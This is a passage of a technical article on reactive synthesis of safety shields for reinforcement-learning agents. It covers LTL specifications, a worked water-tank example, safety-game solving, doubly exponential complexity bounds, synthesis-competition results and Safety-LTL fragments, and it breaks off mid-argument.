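# Computational limits of reactive synthesis for safety shields

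## What a shield is and how it is computed

A shield is a program that watches a learning agent and keeps it from taking actions that could lead it to violate a safety rule. Engineers compute the shield before the agent starts, using an exact statement of the rule and a model of how the agent's surroundings may respond to its actions. They do this with reactive synthesis, a field of computer science that automatically derives a controller that satisfies a specification whatever inputs the environment sends. Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1962. Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 to enforce safety properties on running systems, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted them to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

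In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly picks an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward from the environment, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. The agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of those trials may do harm. A shield is meant to guarantee safety both during and after training. Penalties for bad outcomes help, but they give no such guarantee, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

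A shield can sit at two places in the loop. In pre-shielding, the shield acts before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. This requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. Several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. In post-shielding, the shield sits between the agent and the environment. The agent proposes an action, and the shield passes it on if it is safe or substitutes a safe one if it isn't. This requires no changes to the agent, so it works even for a policy that has finished training.

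Post-shielding complicates learning because the environment may reward a different action from the one the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the proposed action or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. In both cases the shield must stay on after training, because punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action, and the credited reward gives the agent no reason to avoid them. Könighofer and colleagues prefer to assign the reward to the action that the shield executed. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In one of the 2017 experiments, with a robot in a grid of 15 by 9 cells, only the variant with three ranked actions and no punishment found the optimal path.

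A shield's position hardly affects how much computation its synthesis takes, because both kinds are computed the same way until the last step, where one outputs a set of actions and the other a single action.

### The rule and the model

The safety rule enters the computation as a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of time steps. LTL adds a few operators to ordinary Boolean logic:

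- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that.

The running example of Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank, small enough to work through by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and the controller has no say in how much. A valve governs the inflow, which is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and zero when it is closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. There is also a heater, whose energy use depends on the water level in some unknown way. Saving energy is the agent's job to learn, and the shield ignores it. With one time step per second, the rule reads:

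```
  G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The first two lines keep the level between its limits. Under the third, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that, or three seconds in total. The fourth line is the same rule for opening.

Every line here is a safety property, meaning that any violation can be detected from a finite stretch of behaviour. Once the tank has overflowed, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The tank is eventually half full" is not a safety property, because the tank may always reach that level later. Adding a deadline makes it one, because "half full within ten minutes" is violated if the tank has not reached that level when the ten minutes are up.

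Since violations show in finite time, a finite-state machine can catch them. The specification automaton reads the behaviour step by step, keeps in its state whatever it needs to remember about the past, and enters an error state at the first violation. It is deterministic, meaning that each state and each observed step determine exactly one next state. For the tank it only has to remember how long the valve has kept its present setting, and six states suffice:

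- closed long enough to switch
- open for one step
- open for two steps
- open long enough to switch
- closed for one step
- closed for two steps

On every transition, the automaton also checks the level using three coarse labels (below 1 litre, 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres). It accepts only the middle label, so its limits are one litre stricter than the formula's at each end. The thresholds given later depend on these stricter limits.

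An automaton of this sort detects an overflow only when it happens, which is too late. A car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, and how early depends on how the car moves. Computing a shield therefore requires a second input, the environment model, which is a finite description of how the environment may respond to each action. The model can be crude as long as it is conservative, meaning that it includes every behaviour the real environment can show. It may also include behaviours that never occur. It omits the probabilities that reinforcement learning normally uses and treats unlikely and likely responses alike. The model of the tank has 100 states, one for each one-litre slice of the water level. In one step with the valve open, the level stays the same or rises by up to 2 litres. With the valve closed, it stays the same or falls by up to 1 litre.

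Classical shielding still needs a model, as it did in 2017; *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair* (2025) describes it as typically dependent on a "safety abstraction of the environment". The model is also the weak point of the guarantee because, as Könighofer and colleagues stress, a shield cannot protect against anything relevant to safety that the model leaves out. For example, a shield for the tank that assumes a maximum inflow of 2 litres per second guarantees nothing if a burst pipe delivers 5.

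### Solving the safety game

The specification automaton and the environment model together define a game between the agent and the environment. Each state of this product game consists of one state from each machine. At each step, the agent picks an action, the environment picks a response that the model allows, and both machines advance. The agent loses if the specification automaton enters its error state and wins if play continues forever without reaching it. A game with this winning condition is called a safety game. Treating the environment as an opponent means that the shield must work for every response the model allows.

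For the tank, 6 automaton states times 100 level slices give 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues count 602 states because they add two more. All violations of the specification lead to a single error state. All environment responses that contradict the model lead to a single "paradise" state, from which the agent's side always wins, because the shield's guarantee applies only when the environment satisfies the model's assumptions.

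The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Put all unsafe states into a set $D$.
2. Add every state from which the environment can force a move into $D$ whatever the agent does. That is, for each action $a$ the environment has some response $e$ that leads into $D$.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. Call the remaining states the winning region $W$. In each state of $W$, allow exactly those actions after which every possible response leads to a state in $W$.

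With $\delta(s,a,e)$ for the state that follows $s$ when the agent plays $a$ and the environment answers $e$, one round of step 2 is

$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a \text{ there is an } e \text{ with } \delta(s,a,e) \in D_i \,\}.$$

In this version, from Könighofer and colleagues, the agent moves first. In the 2017 formulation, the environment moves first, which swaps the two quantifiers (there is an $e$ such that for every $a$...). The rest of the procedure is the same.

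The loop must stop because $D$ only grows and the number of states is finite. To avoid rescanning the whole graph in each round, the program keeps a count of the actions that are still safe at each state. When a state joins $D$, the program follows the transitions into it backwards, strikes out each action that could lead there, and lowers the count at the state where that action starts. A state whose count reaches zero also joins $D$. The program follows each transition at most once, so the running time is linear in the size of the game graph, counting both states and transitions. When the loop ends, the actions that remain in $W$ are the shield.

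If the initial state ends up in $D$, no shield exists for this specification and model. The algorithm therefore also decides realizability, which is whether a suitable controller exists. If none does, the practical options are to weaken the requirements or, where the facts allow it, to make the model less pessimistic.

### The tank, solved

At the lower end, suppose the valve has been closed for two steps and the level is between 1 and 2 litres. The valve must stay closed for one more step, during which a litre may drain away and take the level below 1. The first round of the algorithm puts this state into $D$, along with the state that has the same level and a valve closed for only one step. The second round adds the state with the valve closed for one step and the level between 2 and 3 litres, because the environment can force the play from there into the first of those two states.

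One step earlier, the valve has been open long enough to switch and the level is between 3 and 4 litres. This state stays in the winning region because the agent can leave the valve open. The shield forbids closing it, however, because three seconds with the valve closed can take the level to between 2 and 3 litres, then to between 1 and 2, then below 1. Closing is permitted only at 4 litres or more. The outflow might be zero for those three seconds, which would make closing harmless, but the shield must account for every evolution that the model allows.

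The shield handles the upper limit the same way. An open valve can add 2 litres per second and stays open for at least three seconds, so opening it at level $\ell$ can bring the tank to $\ell + 3 \times 2$ litres before the agent may close it again. The automaton allows at most 99 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above $99 - 6 = 93$ litres. An ordinary monitor that compared the current level with the limit would let the valve open at 95 litres, and the level could then exceed 99 before the agent could close the valve.

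Carried through for all levels between 1 and 99 litres, this arithmetic puts nine states into $D$:

| Valve | Levels from which the agent has already lost |
|---|---|
| closed for one step | 1 to 3 litres |
| closed for two steps | 1 to 2 litres |
| open for one step | 95 to 99 litres |
| open for two steps | 97 to 99 litres |

Nine of the 588 states inside the permitted band are not winning, which is consistent with the remark by Alshiekh and colleagues that all but a few states of the game are winning. In all nine, the valve rule leaves the agent no choice. The shield has to act several seconds ahead to keep the agent from entering them.

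The authors report that synthesis for the tank took less than a second on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. Synthesis took 0.6 and 2 seconds for their grid worlds, and 2 seconds for a simulated car that must not hit a wall. In the tank experiment, the shielded agents reached an optimal policy sooner than the unshielded ones.

### Why the shield forbids no more than it must

The shield from step 4 is maximally permissive, which means it allows every action from which safety can still be guaranteed. A shield that restricted the valve to one fixed pattern might also be safe, but it would leave the agent little to learn. Every safety game that the agent can win has a maximally permissive solution, because every allowed action leads to a state in $W$ whatever the environment does, and every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action. The shield can therefore permit all of these actions,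 and the agent can choose freely among them at each step without ever running out of safe ones.

Conversely, if the shield forbids an action, the environment has some response to it that leads into $D$, where the environment can force a violation within finitely many steps. No correct shield could therefore allow that action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this direction for the probabilistic setting of reinforcement learning. They construct an environment that agrees with the model and gives every response the model allows a positive probability. In that environment, the forbidden action carries a non-zero risk of violation, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.

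The proof also shows that the shield is "minimal" only relative to the model. It forbids as little as possible given only the model, but some of the actions it forbids may be harmless in the actual environment. A shield computed from a cruder model will forbid more of these harmless actions.

All this depends on the requirement being a safety property. Suppose the shield also had to ensure that the tank eventually fills. Waiting one more second is always acceptable, but a shield that allows the delay every time could leave the tank unfilled forever. Goals of this kind do not, in general, have a single most permissive shield.

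### A linear algorithm and a large graph

A computer can solve a game of 602 states almost instantly, since each transition takes only a few operations. Könighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle environment models with billions of states, but they also list computational effort among the drawbacks of shielding and warn that real applications may require far more states.

The two statements are compatible because the algorithm that computes the shield runs in time linear in the size of the game graph, which a program generates from an engineer's formula and description of the environment. For the tank, four lines of logic and a few flow rates expand to only 602 states. In general, though, the number of model states can grow exponentially with the number of components that the model tracks, and for unrestricted LTL the step from formula to controller can take doubly exponential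 time. The remaining question is how much of this growth one can avoid without giving up the guarantee.

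## Why full linear temporal logic costs doubly exponential time

The four lines of logic for the water tank became an automaton with six states, but some formulas that fit on half a page have no deterministic automaton small enough for any computer to store. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because the translation has two steps and each can increase the size exponentially.

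### From a formula to a game

*Reactive Synthesis* (2018) describes the standard procedure for LTL. The procedure has no separate environment model, so engineers write what they know about the environment into the formula as assumptions.

1. Translate the formula into a nondeterministic automaton.
2. Convert this automaton into an equivalent deterministic one.
3. Treat the deterministic automaton as the board of a game. At each step the environment picks the inputs, the controller picks the outputs, and the automaton moves to its next state.
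4. Solve the game. If the controller can win from the initial state, its winning strategy is the controller that the engineer wanted. If it can't, the formula is unrealizable.

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same observed step. For LTL, it accepts a behaviour if at least one sequence of choices satisfies the Büchi condition, meaning that the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

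In the translation from LTL, each state is a set of subformulas that the rest of the input must satisfy. If the set contains F p, for example, the automaton can either check that p holds now and drop F p, or keep F p for the next step. A formula of length $n$ has at most $n$ subformulas, so there are at most $2^n$ sets of them. Tracking acceptance increases this slightly, to $2^{O(n)}$ states, where $O(n)$ means at most a constant times $n$.

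The usual way to make an automaton deterministic is to track the set of states it could currently be in. An automaton with $m$ states has $2^m$ such sets. For infinite behaviours the sets alone are not enough, because they don't show whether any single run keeps returning to an accepting state. Shmuel Safra's 1988 construction stores this missing information and needs $2^{O(m \log m)}$ states. Since a formula of length $n$ gives an automaton with $m = 2^{O(n)}$ states, the deterministic automaton has $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states.

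The result is usually a parity automaton. Each state has a number, and the automaton accepts a behaviour if the largest number that recurs forever is even. The game on such an automaton is a parity game, which is harder to solve than the tank's safety game. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, but the known algorithms are fast enough that step 4 does not add a third exponential.

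### Why the game needs a deterministic automaton

Step 2 is needed because playing the game on the smaller, nondeterministic automaton can give the wrong answer. For example, every behaviour satisfies the formula X r ∨ X ¬r, where r is an input from the environment, because r is either true or false at the next step. A nondeterministic automaton for this formula can branch at the first step into one state that requires r and another that requires ¬r. In a game on this automaton, the controller's side would have to choose a branch before the environment sends the value of r. The environment would then send the opposite value, and the controller would lose even though the formula cannot be violated.

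A nondeterministic automaton accepts a behaviour if at least one sequence of choices meets its acceptance condition, but the right choice at each step may depend on inputs that arrive much later. A controller has only the inputs received so far, so it may be unable to identify that choice in time. A deterministic automaton avoids this problem because its state after each step depends only on the past.

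### A rule about repeated blocks

Suppose the environment sends blocks of $n$ bits, one after another. At some point it announces a final block, and this block must differ from every block before it. Let "start" mark the first bit of each ordinary block and "final" the first bit of the announced one, which comes at most once. Let "bit" be the value of the current bit, and write $X^i$ for $i$ "next" operators in a row. The rule is then

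$$G\Big(\text{start} \rightarrow (D_0 \lor D_1 \lor \dots \lor D_{n-1})\Big)$$

$$D_i = \big(X^i\,\text{bit} \land G(\text{final} \rightarrow X^i\,\neg\text{bit})\big) \lor \big(X^i\,\neg\text{bit} \land G(\text{final} \rightarrow X^i\,\text{bit})\big)$$

In words, every ordinary block differs from the announced one in at least one position $i$. Each $D_i$ contains four runs of $i$ "next" operators. Together, the $D_i$ contain $2n(n-1)$ of these operators, so the formula's length grows roughly with $n^2$.

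A nondeterministic automaton for this rule is fairly small. At the start, it picks which of the $2^n$ blocks the environment will announce. It checks that every ordinary block differs from the pick and, when the announcement comes, that the pick was right. It has to store the picked block, the position within the current block, and whether a difference has turned up. With $n = 5$, a few hundred states are enough.

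A deterministic automaton cannot guess which block will be announced, so its state must record exactly which blocks have occurred. Suppose two histories contain different sets of blocks. Then some block $w$ occurs in one history and not in the other. If the environment now announces $w$, one history becomes a violation and the other does not. An automaton that was in the same state after both histories would classify them the same way and get one wrong. The automaton therefore needs at least one state for every set of $n$-bit blocks, and since there are $2^n$ blocks, there are $2^{2^n}$ such sets.

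| $n$ | "Next" operators in the formula | Possible blocks | Minimum number of deterministic states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 40 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | about 18 billion billion |

The rule is a safety property, even though it depends on events far in the past, because any violation can be detected by the end of the announced block. Goals such as "eventually" are therefore not the only source of the doubly exponential running time.

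### A large automaton does not always need a large controller

The automaton has to accept or reject every possible behaviour, while a controller only has to produce good ones. Suppose the environment sends the ordinary blocks, all beginning with 0, and the controller chooses the final block. The controller can always send a block of ones, which only requires counting to $n$, and it can ignore the earlier blocks. The deterministic automaton for the same rule still has to tell apart all sets of blocks that begin with 0, of which there are 4.3 billion at $n = 6$.

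In other cases the controller does need the memory. If the environment sends all the blocks and the controller must report, with one output bit, whether the final block is new, it must distinguish all $2^{2^n}$ sets of blocks. For $n = 5$, a list of the controller's states has more than 4 billion entries, but a program of a few lines can implement the same controller with 32 bits of memory, one for each possible block.

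Nobody knows whether a program can always be this much smaller than the list of states. *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (2012) shows that if every realizable LTL formula had a program of at most exponential size, then EXPSPACE (the problems solvable with exponential memory) would equal 2EXPTIME, which has not been proved or refuted. The paper also shows that all these formulas have programs of exponential size if every problem in EXPTIME has circuits of polynomial size, which is also an open question.

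### Why no algorithm avoids the cost on every input

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that no better translation can avoid the two exponentials, and Rosner gave a fuller treatment in his 1992 doctoral thesis. LTL realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete. The procedure above solves it in doubly exponential time, and every other problem in 2EXPTIME can be translated into it efficiently.

The proof encodes the computation of an alternating Turing machine as a synthesis problem. Such a machine makes two kinds of choice. At an existential choice, at least one option must lead to acceptance, while at a universal choice, every option must. The computation is therefore a game between a player who wants the machine to accept and an opponent who does not. In the synthesis problem, the controller makes the existential choices and the environment makes the universal ones.

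The machine's tape may have exponentially many cells, too many for a formula of reasonable length to list. The formula can instead require the controller to write out the whole tape after every step of the machine, cell by cell, with a binary address on each cell. The environment may challenge any cell the controller has just written. The formula then compares the challenged cell's address, bit by bit, with the addresses in the previous copy of the tape, using the same device as the repeated-block rule. Where the addresses match, the new content must follow from the old content and the machine's rules. Because the challenge comes only after the cell is written, the controller can't limit correct content to the cells that the environment will check.

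The formula's length is polynomial in the size of the machine and its input, and the formula is realizable exactly when the machine accepts. *Reactive Synthesis* notes that deciding acceptance for alternating machines with exponential space is 2EXPTIME-complete. Some problems in 2EXPTIME provably take more than exponential time, regardless of open questions such as whether P equals NP. So no algorithm can decide LTL realizability in single exponential time on all inputs.

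### Searching for a small controller

Engineers can fairly object that nobody writes specifications that simulate Turing machines. Real specifications are short, and the tank's formula needed six states. The lower bound establishes only that some formulas are hard, not how often engineers will meet them. If hard formulas are rare, a method that does well on ordinary ones could be enough. Tool developers have tried to exploit this in two ways.

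Bounded synthesis, which Sven Schewe and Bernd Finkbeiner introduced in 2007, is designed for cases where a small controller exists. It fixes a number of states $k$ and uses a constraint solver to look for a machine with $k$ states that satisfies the formula. If there is none, it tries a larger $k$.

This avoids determinization because the tool searches over complete machines. Once a machine is fixed, so is its response to every input sequence, and no choice has to be made before the inputs arrive. The tool can therefore use a nondeterministic automaton that accepts violations of the formula. A machine is correct if none of its behaviours has an accepting run in that automaton.

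Bounded synthesis finds a controller at a small $k$ if the controller can always answer with a block of ones, but if it has to report whether a five-bit block is new, the search succeeds only once $k$ passes 4 billion. For an unrealizable formula, increasing $k$ does not produce an answer in practice, so the tool has to search in parallel for a winning strategy for the environment.

### Building only part of the game

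The other approach keeps the deterministic automaton but builds it piece by piece, stopping as soon as the finished part determines who wins. The synthesis tool Strix made this approach competitive. Strix won all official LTL categories in its first year at the annual reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP (*The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)*, 2019). *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) lists bounded synthesis among the approaches that had won in earlier years and reports that Strix has significantly outperformed it.

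Newer translations from LTL make this possible because they label each automaton state with the formulas still to be satisfied. A program can compute a state's successors from its label alone, without building the rest of the automaton. The labels also give some indication of which moves are promising. Křetínský and colleagues give the example ¬a ∨ G F(a ∧ X b). A controller that sets a can make it false at the first step, which satisfies the formula at once. If it makes a true, it must ensure that a is followed immediately by b infinitely often.

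SemML adds a machine-learning model, trained on 1,000 synthetic formulas, that ranks the moves to explore. The tool tries to solve the partial game whenever every known controller state has at least one explored move and every known environment state has all its moves explored. It counts unexplored states as lost for the player whose win it is trying to prove, so a win in the partial game is also a win in the full one. If neither player wins yet, the tool adds more moves. A bad ranking slows the tool down but can't produce a wrong answer.

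How much this saves depends on the formula. Arbiters, circuits that share a resource among several clients, by design require the tool to explore nearly the whole state space, so guidance only adds overhead. Guidance helps more with formulas that are unrealizable because of one contradiction deep in an otherwise sound specification, since the tool only has to find that contradiction. The developers also tested 200 synthetic formulas whose automata were known to have more than 20,000 states. With a limit of 30 minutes per formula, SemML solved 83 and Strix solved 30. Neither solved the other 117.

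Bounded synthesis and partial exploration both stop at the first controller that works, but a maximally permissive shield has to list every safe action. Its computation must therefore cover every state the agent could reach by safe actions, including states that a single well-chosen controller would never visit.

### Results from the synthesis competition

The SYNTCOMP competition is the best available test of whether hard formulas are rare. It has run since 2014 and added a track for full LTL in 2016, according to *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)* (2016). *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that in the 2025 LTL synthesis track, the tool ltlsynt solved 1,297 of 1,586 benchmarks and SemML solved 1,295. Their order means little, because *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026), which presents improvements to ltlsynt, attributes ltlsynt's win to a technical defect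 in SemML.

Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, reran the 2025 set, which they count as 1,585 benchmarks, with a repaired and improved version of their tool. They allowed 30 minutes per benchmark. All the tools solved 924 benchmarks in under 10 seconds, and none solved 128 of them at all. The totals depend on whether a tool only has to decide realizability or must also output a controller, either as an explicit state machine or as a circuit:

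| Tool | Realizability decided | State machine produced | Circuit produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

These measurements come from developers comparing their own tool with its rivals, though on a public benchmark set. The ltlsynt result is the most relevant to the objection because ltlsynt, unlike Strix and SemML, normally constructs the whole automaton, apart from shortcuts such as a check for obvious strategies. It still decides 83% of the set. The full deterministic automaton therefore seems small enough to build for most of these formulas, and partial exploration adds about 6 percentage points to the share decided.

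These percentages depend heavily on how the organizers chose the benchmarks, so they support the objection less than they seem to. Most of the benchmarks belong to families, each built from one formula with a parameter such as the number of clients. According to a 2025 paper by Křetínský and colleagues, raising the parameter by one often more than doubles the state space. A family therefore has many trivial members, a few that are hard but solvable, and many larger ones that are out of reach. On the 2024 set, SemML solved 49 benchmarks that Strix did not, but on many of the realizable families it solved just one more member than Strix. Organizers could make the solved share as low as they liked by adding benchmarks with larger parameters.

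Running times show the same sharp boundary. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave ltlsynt 10 minutes for each of the 433 benchmarks from 2025 that the organizers had marked as realizable. It solved 396, taking 4.6 seconds on average and about 5 minutes at most. Of the other 37, it timed out on 34 and crashed on 3. The absence of any successes in the second half of the allotted time suggests that doubling the limit would have gained little.

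So the objection holds only for a specification that stays at a fixed, modest size. If synthesis takes a second for one formula, an engineer can't assume that it will take only a minute for a version with two more components.

### Guessing a controller and checking it

*Natural Synthesis* takes a different approach to the 2025 benchmarks, using a large language model to read the specification and write a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. If the language model classifies the specification as unrealizable, it instead writes a circuit for the environment that defeats every controller. A model checker, a program that exhaustively verifies a design, then either proves the circuit correct or returns a counterexample, which the language model uses to repair the circuit. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 benchmarks at the first attempt and 1,467 after up to two repairs, but only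 123 with its reasoning switched off.

The paper compares this with the 1,297 benchmarks that ltlsynt solved in the competition. The lead shrinks from 170 benchmarks to between 55 and 92 against the later figures for SemML 2.0, depending on the output required. The language model ran on far more powerful hardware than the synthesis tools, so the counts do not show which method needs less computation.

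None of this conflicts with the lower bound, which applies to algorithms that answer correctly on every input. The language model can fail, and a failure doesn't show whether a controller exists. Checking a controller can also take too long. When Egolf and colleagues ran a model checker on the 396 controllers from ltlsynt, it timed out on 42 of them after 10 minutes.

Part of the advantage probably comes from the form of the output. One benchmark requires a completion detector, a circuit that signals when each of 27 clients has reported at least once since the last signal. The controller has to track which clients have reported, and there are about 134 million possible combinations. The Verilog solution does this with a 27-bit register and a few lines of code that update it.

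## Safety specifications: how much cheaper they are

A shield enforces only safety properties, but synthesizing one can still take doubly exponential time, as it can for full LTL. A safety game can be solved in time linear in the size of its graph, but that graph is built from an automaton for the specification, and even a short safety formula may require an automaton too large to build. The repeated-block rule, for example, is a safety property whose automaton is doubly exponential in size, so a linear-time algorithm doesn't make the resulting game practical to solve.

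The gain from restricting specifications to safety properties depends mostly on the specification language. Two languages can express the same safety properties and still differ by an exponential in worst-case synthesis time.

### What safety does save

For a safety formula, the deterministic automaton only has to detect violations, so it does not need Safra's construction. The synthesis program can start from a nondeterministic automaton that reads finite histories and accepts those that already contain a violation. The program then only needs the subset construction, which tracks the set of states this automaton could be in. A set that contains an accepting state counts as an error.

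For a nondeterministic automaton with $m = 1{,}000$ states, the exponent in the subset construction's size bound is 1,000, compared with roughly 10,000 for Safra's construction, ignoring constant factors. The subset construction is also far simpler to program, because $m$ bits can represent a set of states.

The game becomes easier too, because a linear-time safety game replaces the parity game.

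Neither saving removes an exponential from the worst case. A safety formula of length $n$ can still require a nondeterministic automaton with $2^{O(n)}$ states, and the number of sets of those states is doubly exponential in $n$.

### Two languages for the same properties

Safety-LTL is the part of LTL that uses only "and", "or", "next" and "release", and allows negation only directly in front of a basic proposition. The formula p R q ("p releases q") means that q holds up to and including the first step at which p holds, or forever if p never does. "Always q" is the special case in which p is false. Without "until" and "eventually", a formula cannot require something to happen at an unspecified later time, so every Safety-LTL formula expresses a safety property.

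The other language looks backwards. It has operators that mirror those of LTL:

- Y p ("yesterday"): p held at the previous step.
- O p ("once"): p holds now or held at some earlier step.
- H p ("historically"): p holds now and held at every earlier step.
- p S q ("since"): q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every step after that.

A past-time safety rule has the form G α, where α uses only these backward-looking operators. Suppose a robot arm must stay still forever once an alarm has sounded. In Safety-LTL, the rule is G(alarm → G still). In past-time form, it is G(O alarm → still), which means "at every step, if the alarm has ever sounded, the arm is not moving".

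Safety-LTL and past-time rules can each express every safety property that LTL can. In *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023) found that realizability for controllers that run forever is 2EXPTIME-complete for Safety-LTL, as it is for full LTL, but EXPTIME-complete for past-time rules.

The proof that Safety-LTL is so hard goes through a problem that looks like its opposite:

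1. Start with LTL specifications for finite runs, where the controller decides when the run ends. De Giacomo and Vardi showed in 2015 that realizability for these is 2EXPTIME-complete.
2. Add an output with which the controller marks the end of the run, and rewrite the formula so that its requirements apply only before the mark. The new formula uses "next" and "until" but not "release".
3. Swap the players. The controller can satisfy a formula exactly when the environment cannot force its negation, and negating a formula built from "next" and "until" gives one built from "next" and "release". That is a Safety-LTL formula.

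A single-exponential algorithm for Safety-LTL would therefore also solve the finite-run problem in single exponential time, which is impossible.

### Why looking back gives smaller automata

A program can evaluate a past-time formula with one stored bit for each subformula. Take p S q. It holds at step $t$ if q holds at $t$, or if p holds at $t$ and p S q already held one step earlier:

$$(p\,S\,q)_t = q_t \lor \big(p_t \land (p\,S\,q)_{t-1}\big)$$

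The other operators have similar update rules. A past-time formula of length $m$ has at most $m$ subformulas, so the automaton has at most $2^{O(m)}$ states. It is deterministic as constructed because the truth of each subformula depends only on what has happened so far. The alarm rule needs one bit, which records whether the alarm has sounded.

A formula about the future leaves obligations for later steps, and an "or" can leave several alternative sets of obligations. A deterministic automaton must track all the alternatives still open, which causes the second exponential blowup.

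The same counting shows that any past-time version of the repeated-block rule must have length at least some constant times $2^n$, because the rule needs at least $2^{2^n}$ deterministic states and a past-time formula of length $m$ yields at most $2^{O(m)}$. A version close to that length exists, with one clause for each possible block $w$, requiring that if the announced block is $w$, then $w$ has not occurred before. This takes 32 clauses for $n = 5$ and more than a million for $n = 20$, where the future-time formula needs only 760 "next" operators.

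Writing a property in past-time form does not make synthesis any easier. The minimal automaton is the same whichever formula the engineer starts from. The past-time algorithm takes time exponential in the length of its formula, but that formula may be exponentially longer than the equivalent future-time formula, so the worst case is still doubly exponential in the length of the future-time formula.

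Artale and colleagues inferred from their 2023 results that either some Safety-LTL formulas are exponentially shorter than any past-time equivalent, or an exponential-time algorithm can always find a past-time equivalent of polynomial length. They conjectured the former, and *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2024) still lists the question as open. The counting argument appears to settle it in favour of the conjecture, since it uses only the two bounds on the number of states. The length of the future-time formula grows with $n^2$, but it grows only linearly if the environment sends all $n$ bits of a block at once on separate signals, because the rule then needs no "next" operators.

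The 2024 paper proves that past-time formulas can also be exponentially shorter. Its example uses signals $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n$ and requires each later step to match the first step on $p_1$ to $p_n$ exactly when it matches on $p_0$. A past-time formula can identify the first step as the only one with no previous step, so the formula's length grows linearly with $n$. Without past operators, every LTL formula for the property is exponentially long. Synthesis from Safety-LTL would therefore require running a doubly exponential algorithm on an exponentially long formula.

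### A doubtful entry: only "next" and "always"

Artale and colleagues (2023) also list realizability as EXPTIME-complete for Safety-LTL without "release", where the only temporal operators are "next" and "always". Their proof that exponential time is enough relies on a claim that, for every such formula, a deterministic automaton of singly exponential size can recognize the violations.

The repeated-block rule contradicts this claim. Its only temporal operators are "next" and "always", yet its deterministic automaton is doubly exponential. In *Deterministic Generators and Games for LTL Fragments*, first presented in 2001, Alur and La Torre had already found the same growth for formulas that use "eventually" instead of "always". If these formulas use "and" as their only connective, their deterministic automata are exponential in size, even with "next". If "or" is also allowed, the automata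 can be doubly exponential, even without "next". Negation turns "eventually" into "always" without changing the number of deterministic states.

Realizability may be easier than the size of the automaton suggests, because an algorithm may not need to build all of it. The longest path without repeated states in these automata has only singly exponential length, and Alur and La Torre use this to solve the corresponding games in exponential space. They also cite a matching lower bound, but for a larger fragment that mixes "eventually" and "always" formulas. If that bound holds for "always" formulas alone, the EXPTIME entry could be right only if EXPTIME equals EXPSPACE, which nobody has proved.

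The abstract of Artale and colleagues' March 2025 revision still gives the range from EXPTIME-complete to 2EXPTIME-complete and does not single out this fragment. Until someone supplies a different proof, it is safer to treat the fragment as EXPTIME-hard and solvable in exponential space. The results for Safety-LTL and for past-time rules do not depend on the faulty claim.

### A claimed shortcut and where it fails

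In December 2021, Arteche and Hermo announced in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* that realizability for all of Safety-LTL is EXPTIME-complete. This cannot be true if the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. The result would matter a great deal for shields, since it would lower the complexity in the size of the specification by one exponential without requiring extra work from the engineer.

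They planned to translate any Safety-LTL formula into the form α ∧ G ψ, where α constrains the outputs at the first step and ψ contains no temporal operator except "next". The new formula would have to be realizable exactly when the original was, but it would not have to mean the same thing, and the translation could add new outputs for the controller to set.

The trouble shows in the rule for "or". Suppose the two halves of a disjunction have already become $\alpha_1 \land G\,\psi_1$ and $\alpha_2 \land G\,\psi_2$. The translation adds an output $c$ and combines them as

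$$\alpha = (c \rightarrow \alpha_1) \land (\neg c \rightarrow \alpha_2)$$

$$\psi = \big(c \rightarrow (\psi_1 \land X\,c)\big) \land \big(\neg c \rightarrow (\psi_2 \land X\,\neg c)\big)$$

The value of $c$ cannot change after the first step, so the controller must commit at the start to which half will hold.

Now take the rule "no $p_2$ before $p_1$, or no $p_1$ before $p_2$", where both signals are inputs:

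$$\big(p_1\,R\,(p_1 \lor \neg p_2)\big) \lor \big(p_2\,R\,(p_2 \lor \neg p_1)\big)$$

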